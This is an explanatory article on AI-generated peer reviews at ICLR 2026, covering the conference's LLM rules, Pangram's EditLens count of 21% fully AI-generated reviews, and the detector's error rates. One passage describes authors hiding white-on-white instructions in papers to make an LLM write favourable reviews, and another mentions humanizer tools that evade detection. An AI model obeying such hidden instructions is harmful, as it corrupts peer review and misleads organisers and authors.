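# AI-generated peer reviews at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference

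## How ICLR reviews papers and what its 2026 rules said about AI

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three largest machine learning conferences, along with ICML and NeurIPS. Computer scientists value conference papers as highly as other fields value journal articles, so getting a paper into ICLR matters to researchers' careers. In ICLR's peer review, other researchers read each submission, write comments on it and score it, and the organisers accept or reject it largely on that basis.

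Reviewers can now write some or all of a review with a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text in response to text. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs reported that 21% of the reviews submitted for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. If that is true, how serious it is depends partly on how much the conference relies on any single review and on what it had told reviewers they could do.

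### One paper's path to a decision

Authors had to upload their papers by 24 September 2025 to OpenReview, the website that runs ICLR's reviewing and publishes its papers, reviews and discussions. They left their names off because reviewing at ICLR is double blind, meaning that reviewers do not learn who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. ICLR could reject a paper without review if it broke a formal rule. This is called desk rejection, and it involves no judgement of the paper's scientific merit. In its guide for authors, ICLR warned that it could desk-reject a paper if the main text was longer than nine pages or if anything in it showed who the authors were.

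At least one author of each paper also had to register to review three or more other submissions, unless no author had yet published at a major machine learning conference or in an equivalent journal. Anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six. People who review under these rules are called reciprocal reviewers. ICLR called on only some of those who registered, and those it did call on put their own submissions at risk if they reviewed badly.

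The paper then went to an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers. ICLR automatically assigned three reviewers. The area chair could replace up to two of them and had to choose a fourth, according to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, who each supervised about fifteen area chairs. The program chairs, who ranked above the senior area chairs, ran the process and helped settle the hardest cases.

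Reviewers had about three weeks, from 10 October to the start of November. ICLR asked them to read the paper carefully, summarise its claimed contributions, list its strengths and weaknesses, recommend acceptance or rejection with reasons, and put questions to the authors. They also scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and their own confidence from 1 to 5. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of LLM-assisted reviewing, reproduces the wording for soundness, which covers the research methods and whether the evidence supports the central claims. Reviewers gave the paper an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) sets out this scale, on which 6 and above are positive and 10 is a strong accept.

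Reviewers choose the overall rating separately rather than adding up the other scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models how reviewers get from the criteria to the rating. The model includes a random term because reviewers value different things and the same reviewer may judge differently in another setting.

On 11 November, ICLR posted the reviews on OpenReview without the reviewers' names, and a public discussion began. Authors could post a reply, known as a rebuttal, and revise the paper, and reviewers could change their scores. Anyone else with an OpenReview account could comment under their own name. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after the 2025 rebuttals. About 75% of reviewers left their score unchanged, 23% raised it and 1% lowered it. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose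 average score rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same. The papers that rose had also started higher, at 5.2 on average against 4.3, so persuasion does not explain the whole gap. But small changes do matter near the acceptance threshold. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards.

Once the discussion closes, the area chair writes a meta-review, a public summary of the reviews and discussion that ends in a recommendation to accept or reject. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines*, written for the 2025 conference, encourage area chairs to add their own view of the paper and allow them to give less weight to a reviewer who refuses to attend a meeting about a borderline case. Senior area chairs then check that area chairs are applying the same standard. One poor review out of four therefore does not decide the outcome by itself, though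 it does shift the average that everyone else starts from.

A data leak disrupted the ICLR 2026 discussion period. On 27 November ICLR learned of a flaw in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Somebody had already collected and circulated the details of more than ten thousand submissions, and reports of harassment, bribery and collusion followed. According to ICLR's account, the organisers froze the discussion, restored all review texts and scores to their state at the start of the discussion period, and gave every paper a new area chair. The new area chairs could read the authors' replies and any discussion that had taken place, but the reviews and scores they saw were the ones reviewers had submitted before hearing from the authors. The first version of a review therefore counted for more than in a normal year.

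### Why outsiders could count the reviews

ICLR is one of the few venues that publish their entire review process, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Anyone can download the records through OpenReview's API without asking for access. Kargaran and colleagues collected over 74,000 reviews from two years this way, and a detection company could do the same with the 2026 reviews.

In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* (ICLR, 2025), a post from 19 November, the organisers thanked the people who had run such large analyses and said the policy of open reviews had made them possible. But OpenReview shows only the latest version of a review, so anyone who wants the original has to save it when it appears. Reviewers stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them how a review was written, and authors' confidential messages to area chairs are not made public.

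A conference with closed reviews could have just as many AI-generated reviews without outsiders noticing, so a high count at ICLR doesn't show that its reviewers behave worse than others.

### More papers, and more work for each reviewer

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about 3.9 reviews per paper and 4.2 per reviewer. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports 44,831 reviews on 11,553 papers for the year before, also 3.9 per paper. But the average reviewer in 2025 handled only 2.6 papers, according to ICLR's fact sheet for that year.

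| | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Reviews | 44,831 | 76,139 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Reviewers on the committee | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Reviewers who provided reviews | – | 18,054 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 2.6 | 4.2 (3.5 across the whole committee) |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 |
| Accepted papers | 3,704 | 5,355 |
| Accepted, as a share of submissions | 32% | 27.4% |

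Submissions grew by 68% in a year and each paper still got as many reviews as before, so the average reviewer had more work. ICLR's 2026 fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, about 3,600 more than the retrospective, presumably because it includes people who joined the committee but submitted no reviews. The average load rose by about a third if they are counted and by about 60% if they are not. The number of area chairs doubled, and their average load fell from 14.1 papers to about 12, although the new total may include emergency area chairs recruited after the leak. A reviewer with four papers has more reason to look for a shortcut than one with two or three, but these figures cannot show whether anyone took one.

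The acceptance rate needs a gloss as well. The 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, and many of those never reached a decision: authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers desk-rejected 779. Of the 13,763 papers that did get a decision, ICLR accepted about 39%. (The three groups add up to 59 more than the total, so a few papers probably appear in two of them.)

Withdrawn papers had the lowest average rating, at 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones, according to *ICLR 2026 statistics* from Paper Copilot, a site that tracks conference reviewing. Many authors evidently withdrew after seeing their scores. The figure of 3.9 reviews per paper covers all submissions because withdrawn papers received reviews too. Dividing the reviews among only the decided papers would give an implausible 5.5 each.

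### What reviewers could and could not do with an LLM

ICLR did not object in principle to AI in reviewing. For the 2025 conference, it let Thakkar and colleagues run an experiment in which an LLM system sent reviewers private comments on nearly 19,000 reviews, pointing out vague criticism, misreadings and rude remarks. About 27% of those reviewers revised their text in response.

Before the 2026 submission deadline, the program chairs published a blog post called *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026*, which they said they had written without any LLM. It set two rules for authors, reviewers and area chairs. They had to disclose any use of an LLM, and they were responsible for everything in their papers or reviews, including anything an LLM had written. The chairs based both rules on the conference's existing Code of Ethics, so they could apply its penalties, up to desk rejection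 of the offender's own submissions. Desk rejection can only penalize reviewers who have submitted papers, as all reciprocal reviewers have.

As written, the disclosure rule was stricter for reviewers than for authors. In its author guide, ICLR asked for a separate section on LLM use only if an LLM had played a significant part in the ideas or the writing. The review form had a new field for reviewers to state how they had used an LLM, if at all.

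A reviewer who writes a review, has an LLM correct the grammar, and says so in the form is following the rules. The program chairs named grammar and clarity as things an LLM can help with. The reviewer is still responsible for the review if the correction reverses the meaning of a sentence.

Another reviewer who does the same but leaves the field blank has broken a rule and may have their own papers desk-rejected, even though the authors receive the same text and are no worse off. The chairs based this rule on the Code of Ethics, which requires people to acknowledge all contributions to research.

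The last reviewer pastes the whole paper into a chatbot and submits the output. The program chairs saw two potential violations in this case. First, the output may contain false statements about the paper or cite work that does not exist, and the reviewer is responsible for these falsehoods even if they never read them. Second, the reviewer may breach confidentiality. Under the Code, researchers should protect unpublished work, and uploading a submission to a company's chatbot gives it to a third party that neither the authors nor ICLR chose. This risk exists even if everything in the output is correct.

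However, an AI-generated review does not necessarily involve either violation. A model on the reviewer's own computer need not reveal the paper to anyone, and an LLM can write a review without false statements. If the reviewer also ticks the disclosure box, it is hard to say which of the two rules they have broken. The reviewer guide does give some grounds for objecting. In it, ICLR permitted LLMs as a "general-purpose writing assistance tool", a description that does not easily fit writing an entire review. It also told reviewers to read the paper, so anyone who didn't had plainly not done what the conference asked. But ICLR did not ban LLMs from reviewing or declare a review invalid because an LLM had written it. Even an accurate count of AI-generated reviews in 2026 would therefore not be a count of violations. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* tightened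 the rules by requiring reviewers who use an LLM to also submit their own unaided assessment.

The program chairs also addressed authors who hid instructions in their papers, typically in white text on a white background, to make any LLM that read the file write a favourable review. Some authors had begun doing this, and a reviewer who pasted such a paper into a chatbot might unknowingly pass the instruction along. If a positive review resulted, ICLR would treat it as collusion and hold both the author and the reviewer accountable, since the author had asked for a good review and received one, and the reviewer was responsible for whatever the LLM wrote. An author whose hidden text had no effect would still have violated the Code of Ethics by attempting to collude.

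## How Pangram counted 15,899 AI-generated reviews

ICLR posted the reviews on 11 November 2025, and within days authors were complaining that LLMs had written some of them. A blog post titled *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects three examples that circulated widely. One reviewer criticised a paper for "too much empty space", probably because the reviewer had given it to an LLM that could not read the figures and took them for blank areas. Another insisted that important information was missing when it was in the paper, and the authors eventually withdrew it. A third pasted in a chatbot's answer, including the opening lines that described what would follow.

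A false claim that a paper lacks some information is weak evidence of LLM use by itself, because reviewers were overlooking things in papers long before ChatGPT existed. A pasted preamble is stronger evidence because it is very hard to explain without an LLM, although the reviewer may still have read the paper.

The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a more doubtful case, in which researchers withdrew a paper on fine-tuning compressed language models after four rejections. They said the reviewers had asked for experiments and details already in the main text and appendix, including results on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. They accused the reviewers of letting AI tools write the reviews without reading the paper. They may have been right, but they had just been rejected, and a careless human reviewer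 could have made the same mistakes.

Some people collected their own evidence. After a reviewer of submission 7426 deleted an early set of comments, a user called anyruler posted a saved copy in *data_iclr*, with a comparison meant to show how closely the comments resembled ChatGPT's output.

Few authors made such accusations in public. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, searched all 159,775 comments that authors had posted on ICLR 2026 submissions, checked the candidates by hand, and found 58 in which authors accused a specific review of being AI-generated. Many of these authors cited concrete evidence, such as references that did not exist, and in one case the reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT. That is fewer than one accusation per thousand reviews, out of some 75,800. Authors had good reason not to accuse reviewers publicly,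 since the reviewer could still change the paper's score and authors could complain confidentially to the area chair instead. The accusations are therefore evidence that some reviews were AI-generated, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

### A reward, a reply and a week's work

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was among those who became suspicious of the reviews their papers received. The feedback was unusually wordy and asked for statistical analyses that are not standard in the field, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Neubig offered a reward on the social network X to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions for AI-generated text. Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram Labs, replied the next day.

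Pangram published its results on 18 November in a post by Bradley Emi, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025), so the offer, the reply and the analysis together took about a week. Emi wanted to know whether the bad cases were isolated or part of a larger pattern. One author, for example, had reported a review containing 40 AI-generated questions.

Authors were also under suspicion, and Pangram scanned the papers along with the reviews. The Decoder describes a submission called "BrainMIND", on mapping brain activity, in which reviewers found made-up titles in the reference list and "Jane Doe" listed as a co-author of cited work. The authors tried to fix the references, but more errors turned up and they withdrew the paper.

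ICLR responded on 19 November with a post that gave no percentage of its own. Later that month, a report by Miryam Naddaf in the journal Nature brought the figure to readers far outside machine learning. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) retells that report, including its claim that reviewers had two weeks to review five papers each. ICLR's own records show a lighter load, averaging 4.2 reviews in about three weeks, though Bharath Hariharan, the senior program chair for ICLR 2026, acknowledged that the load was high.

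News outlets were still citing the 21% in January 2026, but they were repeating the November finding, not a new count. Pangram's later post *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026* lists Nature and "most recently" The Atlantic among the outlets that had covered the same case study.

### From download to label

Pangram used OpenReview's API to download the submissions as PDFs, along with records called notes, from which it extracted the reviews. It then used different methods for papers and reviews.

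Before checking the papers, Pangram had to extract clean text from them. Ordinary PDF software often mishandled line numbers, images and tables, so Pangram used a text-recognition tool, Mistral OCR. This tool produces Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. LLMs also often write in Markdown, and the notation alone might have led the detector to flag human text, so Pangram converted everything to plain text.

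Pangram then split each paper into segments and ran its classifier on each one. A paper's score is the percentage of its segments that the classifier flagged as AI-generated, so a score of 50% doesn't quite mean that an LLM wrote half the words.

For the reviews, Pangram used a newer model called EditLens, which estimates how much of a text an AI wrote or edited. It sorts reviews into five categories: written by a person without AI, light, medium or heavy AI editing or assistance, and fully AI-generated.

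Pangram also ran EditLens on the ICLR 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and EditLens put none of them in the top category.

The count reflects the reviews as they stood in the first week of the discussion period. Reviewers could edit their reviews after Pangram downloaded them, so anyone who repeats the analysis on today's records may have slightly different texts.

Pangram sells AI detection, so it stood to gain from a striking result. In November 2025 EditLens was available only to customers in a private test, with a public release planned for early December, and Emi ended the post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. That doesn't make the count wrong, and Pangram published its label for every paper and review, so other researchers could test the labels and use them in their own work, as Baumann and colleagues did.

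### The results for reviews and papers

EditLens labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Emi's post gives a rounded total of 70,000, which would make the share almost 23%. ICLR counted 339 more reviews than Pangram did, too few to change the rounded percentage.

Emi also reported that over half of the reviews, including the 21%, had some AI involvement. The post's text does not give exact shares for the other four categories, but later papers allow a rough estimate. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the three middle categories together at 39%. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports that, for a random sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, EditLens classified 44% of the reviews as human-written, 32% as AI-edited and 24% as AI-generated. The AI-generated share is three points above the figure for the whole conference, so the sample's other shares are approximate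 too.

| | Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Fully AI-generated | 15,899 | 21% |
| Reviews | Lightly, medium or heavily AI-edited | – | roughly 32–39% |
| Reviews | Fully human-written | – | roughly 40–44% |
| Papers | More than half AI text | about 1,750 | 9% |
| Papers | Of these, fully AI-generated | 199 | 1% |
| Papers | Between the two groups | about 5,850 | 30% |
| Papers | Mostly human-written | about 11,900 | 61% |

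Each paper received about four reviews, so the fifth of reviews labelled fully AI-generated reached most authors. Baumann and colleagues matched Pangram's labels to about 14,200 papers that stayed in the process until a decision. Of these, 8,108 (57%) had at least one review that EditLens labelled fully AI-generated. Their figures also imply that 93 papers had only reviews with this label.

Pangram found a much lower rate of AI generation in the 19,490 papers. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, quotes Nature as reporting that 199 papers, or 1%, were fully AI-generated. Emi's post gives the number as "several hundred", which is hard to reconcile with 199. Neither figure includes the AI-generated papers that ICLR had desk-rejected and removed from OpenReview before Pangram could download them. Pangram classified another 61% of the papers it analyzed as mostly human-written,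 its label for papers with at most 10% AI-generated text.

The share of reviews that Pangram labeled fully AI-generated (21%) is not comparable with the share of papers (1%), because the two were measured differently. A long paper counts as fully AI-generated only if the classifier flags every segment, so a single human-written section is enough to exclude it. A review is a few hundred words long and gets one label for the whole text. The 9% of papers with more than half AI text are a fairer comparison, though still an inexact one because Pangram used a different model for the papers. On those figures, fully AI-generated reviews were a little over twice as common as papers in which most of the text was AI-generated. A plausible reason for some gap, offered by Plagiarism Today, is that researchers want to write their papers and can do so on their own timetable, whereas the conference makes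 them review to a tight deadline.

### How the finding changed in the retelling

Emi rightly uses the word "predicts" for the 21% figure in the post's title, because EditLens analyzes only the text of a review. It has no information about whether the reviewer read the paper, whose opinions the review contains, or what the reviewer entered in the disclosure field.

A reviewer might read a paper closely, write down the main objections and have an LLM turn the notes into full paragraphs. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) simulated such reviews to test AI detectors in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They gave LLMs key points averaging 163 words, taken from reviews by people, and got back reviews averaging 679 words. Labelling such a review fully AI-generated is nearly right about the wording but badly misleading about the reviewing, because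 a person supplied the judgement. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement, and they complain that people discussed and reported the figure "with little scrutiny".

The count could also be too low. A reviewer can ask a chatbot for criticisms and then write them up in their own words, which a detector that analyzes only wording is unlikely to catch. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* mentions reviews that seemed clearly LLM-generated but that Pangram had not flagged. The share of reviewers who let an LLM judge the paper for them could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

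Emi acknowledged that ICLR allowed LLMs in reviewing and said the aim was not to call out individual offenders. The post nevertheless describes fully AI-generated reviews as likely violations of the Code of Ethics. The label alone cannot support that claim, because ICLR's rules concerned disclosure, false statements and confidentiality, which EditLens does not measure.

The larger figure, over half of reviews, is even easier to misread because it includes reviews in which EditLens detected only light editing. Some of these may be by reviewers who had an LLM correct their English and disclosed it, as the rules allowed.

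Much of this was lost as the figure spread. Slashdot's headline described the conference as "flooded" with reviews "written fully by AI" and didn't mention a detector. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a research paper, describes the 21% as reviews "found to be LLM-generated" and wrongly says that ICLR prohibited reviewers from using AI to generate them. In March 2026, Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that a conference "found" 21% of its peer reviews to be likely AI-generated. This attributes the result to the organisers, but Pangram made the count in response to a researcher's public offer.

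Pangram may have added to the confusion. In the post about EditLens's acceptance, Pangram says it also used the model "in collaboration with the ICLR organizing committee" to identify AI-generated papers and reviews, then refers to the widely covered case study as if the two were one project. The November post doesn't mention a collaboration and describes an analysis of public data that Pangram took on because of Neubig's offer. ICLR replied the next day without presenting the analysis as its own or endorsing the figure.

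## How the detector works and how often it is wrong

When a reviewer drafts a review and has an LLM polish it, the result mixes human and AI writing, and most detectors have no good label for it. Pangram developed EditLens for such mixtures. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a research version of the detector works. Bradley Emi also wrote Pangram's post about ICLR, so the accuracy figures in the paper are the company's own.

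### How EditLens learned to measure editing

Pangram trains its detectors on pairs of texts. For each text written by a person, the company has an LLM write another with the same length, tone and topic, as Aerts explains in *How does Pangram work?* (2026), a post on the company's website. The detector then learns the differences between the two.

For EditLens, Thai and colleagues added human texts that had been edited by AI. They asked three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to make changes such as correcting the grammar, making the text more formal or adding examples. The training set contained 60,000 texts of 75 to 799 words. About 18,800 were human, 22,400 AI-edited and 18,800 fully AI-generated.

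They had the original of every edited text, so they could measure how much the LLM had changed it. They ran both versions through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They took the cosine distance between the two lists, which is 0 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and grows as the content becomes less similar. Three people also compared originals with edits, and their judgements agreed with this measure reasonably well (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

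Two thresholds turn the distance into a target between 0 and 1:

- If the distance is 0.03 or less, the target is 0 and the text counts as human.
- If the distance is 0.15 or more, the target is 1 and the text counts as AI-generated.
- Otherwise, target = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03).

A distance of 0.09, for example, gives a target of 0.5. Thai and colleagues set the lower threshold by looking for edits so small that they would still call the text entirely human, such as one added comma. They set the upper threshold where it best separated the AI-written doubles from the most heavily edited human texts.

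EditLens is a language model trained to predict this target from the finished text, without the original. Pangram likewise had no earlier drafts of the ICLR reviews. The best version estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four bands of editing, then averages the bands' midpoints, weighted by those likelihoods. For example, a text with a 50% likelihood for each of the top two bands gets a score halfway between their midpoints.

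Thai and colleagues sorted scores into three categories (human, AI-edited and AI-generated) using the two cut-offs that worked best on a separate set of texts. For ICLR, Pangram used five categories, which required four cut-offs. Emi's post doesn't include their values.

### Where heavy editing becomes full generation

The figure of 15,899 reviews depends above all on the cut-off between "heavily edited" and "fully AI-generated". Thai and colleagues report no accuracy for that boundary. The nearest thing is a test on 6,000 texts in which EditLens had to separate AI-generated texts from all others, edited and human together. The counts below follow from the accuracy and F1 scores in the paper. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target texts that the detector finds.)

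| EditLens had to pick out | Accuracy | Found | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated texts | 96.4% | about 1,695 of 1,881 (90%) | about 28 of 4,119 (0.7%) |
| AI-edited and AI-generated texts | 93.8% | about 3,848 of 4,119 (93%) | about 102 of 1,881 (5.4%) |

Thai and colleagues write that EditLens almost never confuses human with AI-generated text, so nearly all of the 28 were probably AI-edited. They would make up 1.3% of the edited texts in the test. The rate for heavily edited texts must be higher, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

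On this evidence, EditLens is more likely to miss an AI-generated text than to put an edited one in the top category. But the test used the same three LLMs and the same kinds of text as the training. When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on texts from an LLM not used in training, its average F1 across the three categories fell from 0.904 to 0.850.

The upper threshold is also partly a matter of definition. Thai and colleagues consider a human text AI-generated if an LLM has rewritten it thoroughly enough, and they trained EditLens accordingly. Their measure also responds strongly to added content. When they ran human texts through the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" raised the scores least, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" were among the commands that raised them most. Having an LLM expand notes into a full review is much like asking it to make a text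 more detailed, so EditLens may well put such a review in the top category, which would be correct under its definition.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested this boundary independently. They had three LLMs edit human-written texts, including Wikipedia articles, research abstracts and Reddit posts, and ran the 273,420 edited texts through a small version of EditLens that Pangram had released. It placed 27% of them in the AI-generated range. The share was 1% when the LLM was told to correct grammar and 31% when it was told to add detail. Among texts where the LLM had changed at least 80% of the words, it was 47%.

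These figures are much worse than Pangram's own. The small model has about 3 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for the best version in the paper, and Shan and colleagues chose their own cut-offs. Some of the 47% would also count as AI-generated under Pangram's definition. But the result shows that telling edited from generated text is hard for this kind of detector. A simple statistical model using 14 measures of style, such as the variety of the vocabulary, did far better than the small EditLens.

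A single score also doesn't show what kind of editing took place. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, point out that light changes throughout a text and a complete rewrite of one passage can produce the same score. They built a detector that scores each word instead. Its totals agree closely with EditLens's scores, but they trained it on the EditLens data, so the agreement is not independent support.

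Detectors that give a yes-or-no answer have even more trouble with polished text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after an LLM had lightly refined them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80% after refinement. Whether these flags are errors depends on what they are taken to mean, because an LLM had worked on the texts but had not written the research or, in the ordinary sense, the abstracts.

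### What the 2022 reviews can show

Pangram's main evidence that EditLens works on peer reviews comes from running it on the ICLR 2022 reviews. Reviewers wrote these before ChatGPT existed, so practically every AI label is a false positive. Emi reports that EditLens labelled about 1 in 1,000 of these reviews lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 medium edited, 1 in 10,000 heavily edited and none fully AI-generated.

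This is good evidence that EditLens rarely puts a review written without AI in the top category. A rate of 1 in 10,000 suggests a test set of roughly 10,000 reviews. If so, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 even though the test found no errors. Some 60,000 reviews fell outside the top category in 2026, so even at that higher rate, EditLens would have wrongly placed about 18 reviews in it.

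The error rates are also far below that of the research version, which mislabelled 5.4% of human texts. Pangram presumably used stricter cut-offs for ICLR, or peer reviews are easier to recognise as human than the texts in the paper. Or some of the 2022 reviews may have been in the training data. Emi acknowledges that this was true of some papers used in an earlier check, but does not say whether it was true of the reviews.

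Almost no reviews in 2022 were human judgements polished by an LLM, so that year's reviews cannot show how EditLens labels such text. In 2026 these reviews were common, and they are the ones most likely to be put in the wrong category. Emi's comparison of Pangram's false positive rate to that of a DNA test or a drug test makes sense only for distinguishing purely human text from purely AI-generated text.

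The old reviews also cannot show how many AI-generated reviews EditLens misses, because they contain none. People's writing may also have changed since those reviews were written. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes Alex Kirshner, a writer at Slate, who worries about having started to "internalize" how a chatbot thinks. If reviewers have picked up chatbot habits too, a test on older reviews would underestimate the false positives.

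### How outsiders tested Pangram

The best-known independent test is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), in which Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago audited four detectors, three of them commercial, on human texts and on texts from four LLMs. They proposed that an institution first decide what share of human texts it will accept being flagged, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that limit. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, Pangram was the only detector that stayed within such limits for all four LLMs. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a finance paper that used Pangram because of this audit, describes Pangram's rate of missed AI texts as near zero.

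A 0.5% limit on false positives would still allow about 300 false accusations among the some 60,000 reviews outside the top category. Jabarian and Imas also expect detectors, LLMs and tools for disguising AI text to keep changing, and recommend regular audits.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram correctly classified all 200 human and all 200 AI-generated texts. The test is too small to distinguish an excellent detector from a good one, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of classifying all 200 human texts correctly.

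*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. The "AI" label produced very few false positives, but counting the "mixed" label as well produced many more. This fits the 2022 reviews, where the errors were in the editing categories, and is a reason to trust the 21% figure more than the claim that over half of the ICLR reviews had some AI involvement.

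The most thorough recent test is by Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 LLM versions reduce each to its key points and expand these into a new abstract. Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 original abstracts. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. The share of rewrites it missed also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

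ICLR reviewers could not have used Muse-Glimmer in October 2025, so the worst figure doesn't apply to the count. Nakajima and Mizuno also used a later version of Pangram, tested it on short abstracts, and included no Claude models. But the risk that a detector will miss text from a new generation of LLMs still applies. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detector, trained on OpenAI's models before GPT-5, caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites. Aerts says that new models write much like their predecessors, which lets Pangram recognise them. That held for most of the models they studied but failed badly for two.

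GPT-5 came out about two months before the ICLR reviewing period, and the research version of EditLens was trained only on older LLMs. Pangram may have updated the commercial version by November. If not, EditLens could have missed many reviews written with GPT-5.

The detector can also miss AI text that has been disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after they were run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Editing by hand also makes AI text harder to detect. Thai and colleagues found that EditLens's score fell in 89% of cases when people edited AI-generated texts.

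### From the flagged share to the true share

If the error rates were known, anyone could correct the 21% for them. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. The flagged reviews consist of AI-generated reviews that the detector found and other reviews that it flagged by mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly AI-generated reviews that it finds, so

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

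and, solved for the true share,

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

EditLens flagged 20.97% of the reviews. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the true share of AI-generated reviews is (20.97 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 21%.

| False positive rate | True share if sensitivity is 95% | True share if sensitivity is 80% | Wrong labels among the 15,899 (at 95%) |
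|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22% | 26% | about 6 |
| 1% | 21% | 25% | about 600 |
| 5% | 18% | 21% | about 3,100 |

It is hard to tell which row applies. The 2022 reviews suggest a rate as low as the one in the first row, but the false positive rate in the formula covers every review outside the top category, including AI-edited ones. By Pangram's labels, roughly half of the reviews outside that category were AI-edited. If EditLens makes almost no mistakes on the human-written half, an overall rate of 5% means that it mislabels one AI-edited review in ten.

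If the rate were 1.3%, as Pangram's own test implies, the true share would stay close to 22%. If it were 27%, as Shan and colleagues found for the small model, the overall false positive rate would be about 13.5% and the true share 9%. The 27% is probably too high, since the small model was weaker and the LLM had changed at least 60% of the words in over half of their edited texts. Checks on the ICLR 2026 reviews themselves are a better guide than either figure.

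So mistakes about purely human reviews have little effect on the total, but mistakes about polished ones could change it much more. The total also depends on what counts as AI-generated, and most of this uncertainty disappears if that includes reviews an LLM wrote from a person's detailed notes.

### Why a sound total can contain wrong accusations

At a 1% false positive rate, EditLens would have wrongly flagged about 600 reviews and missed about 800 AI-generated ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimated share of AI-generated reviews would be almost exactly right despite the false accusations. At a 5% rate, the estimated share would be off by only three percentage points, but nearly one in five flagged reviews would be flagged wrongly.

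A detector's flags are less reliable as evidence of rule-breaking than as evidence of AI text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that violations are so rare that even a strong detector would flag more people who followed the rules than people who broke them. Suppose that 2% of reviewers break a rule, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 reviewers, it would flag 18 who broke the rule and 49 who didn't. This is a good reason not to treat the label as proof of misconduct. It is a weaker objection to the 21% as a count of AI text, because AI-generated text was not that rare at ICLR.

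Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia add that a detector can rank reviewers in the wrong order. It will score a reviewer who had an LLM correct the English, which most conferences allow, as more suspicious than one who pasted a confidential paper into a public chatbot but wrote every word of the review.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022 that an open Pangram model and another detector had both scored. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring two such detectors to agree would therefore remove most false flags on purely human text. It would probably help less with human reviews polished with AI, which contain real AI wording that both detectors could flag.

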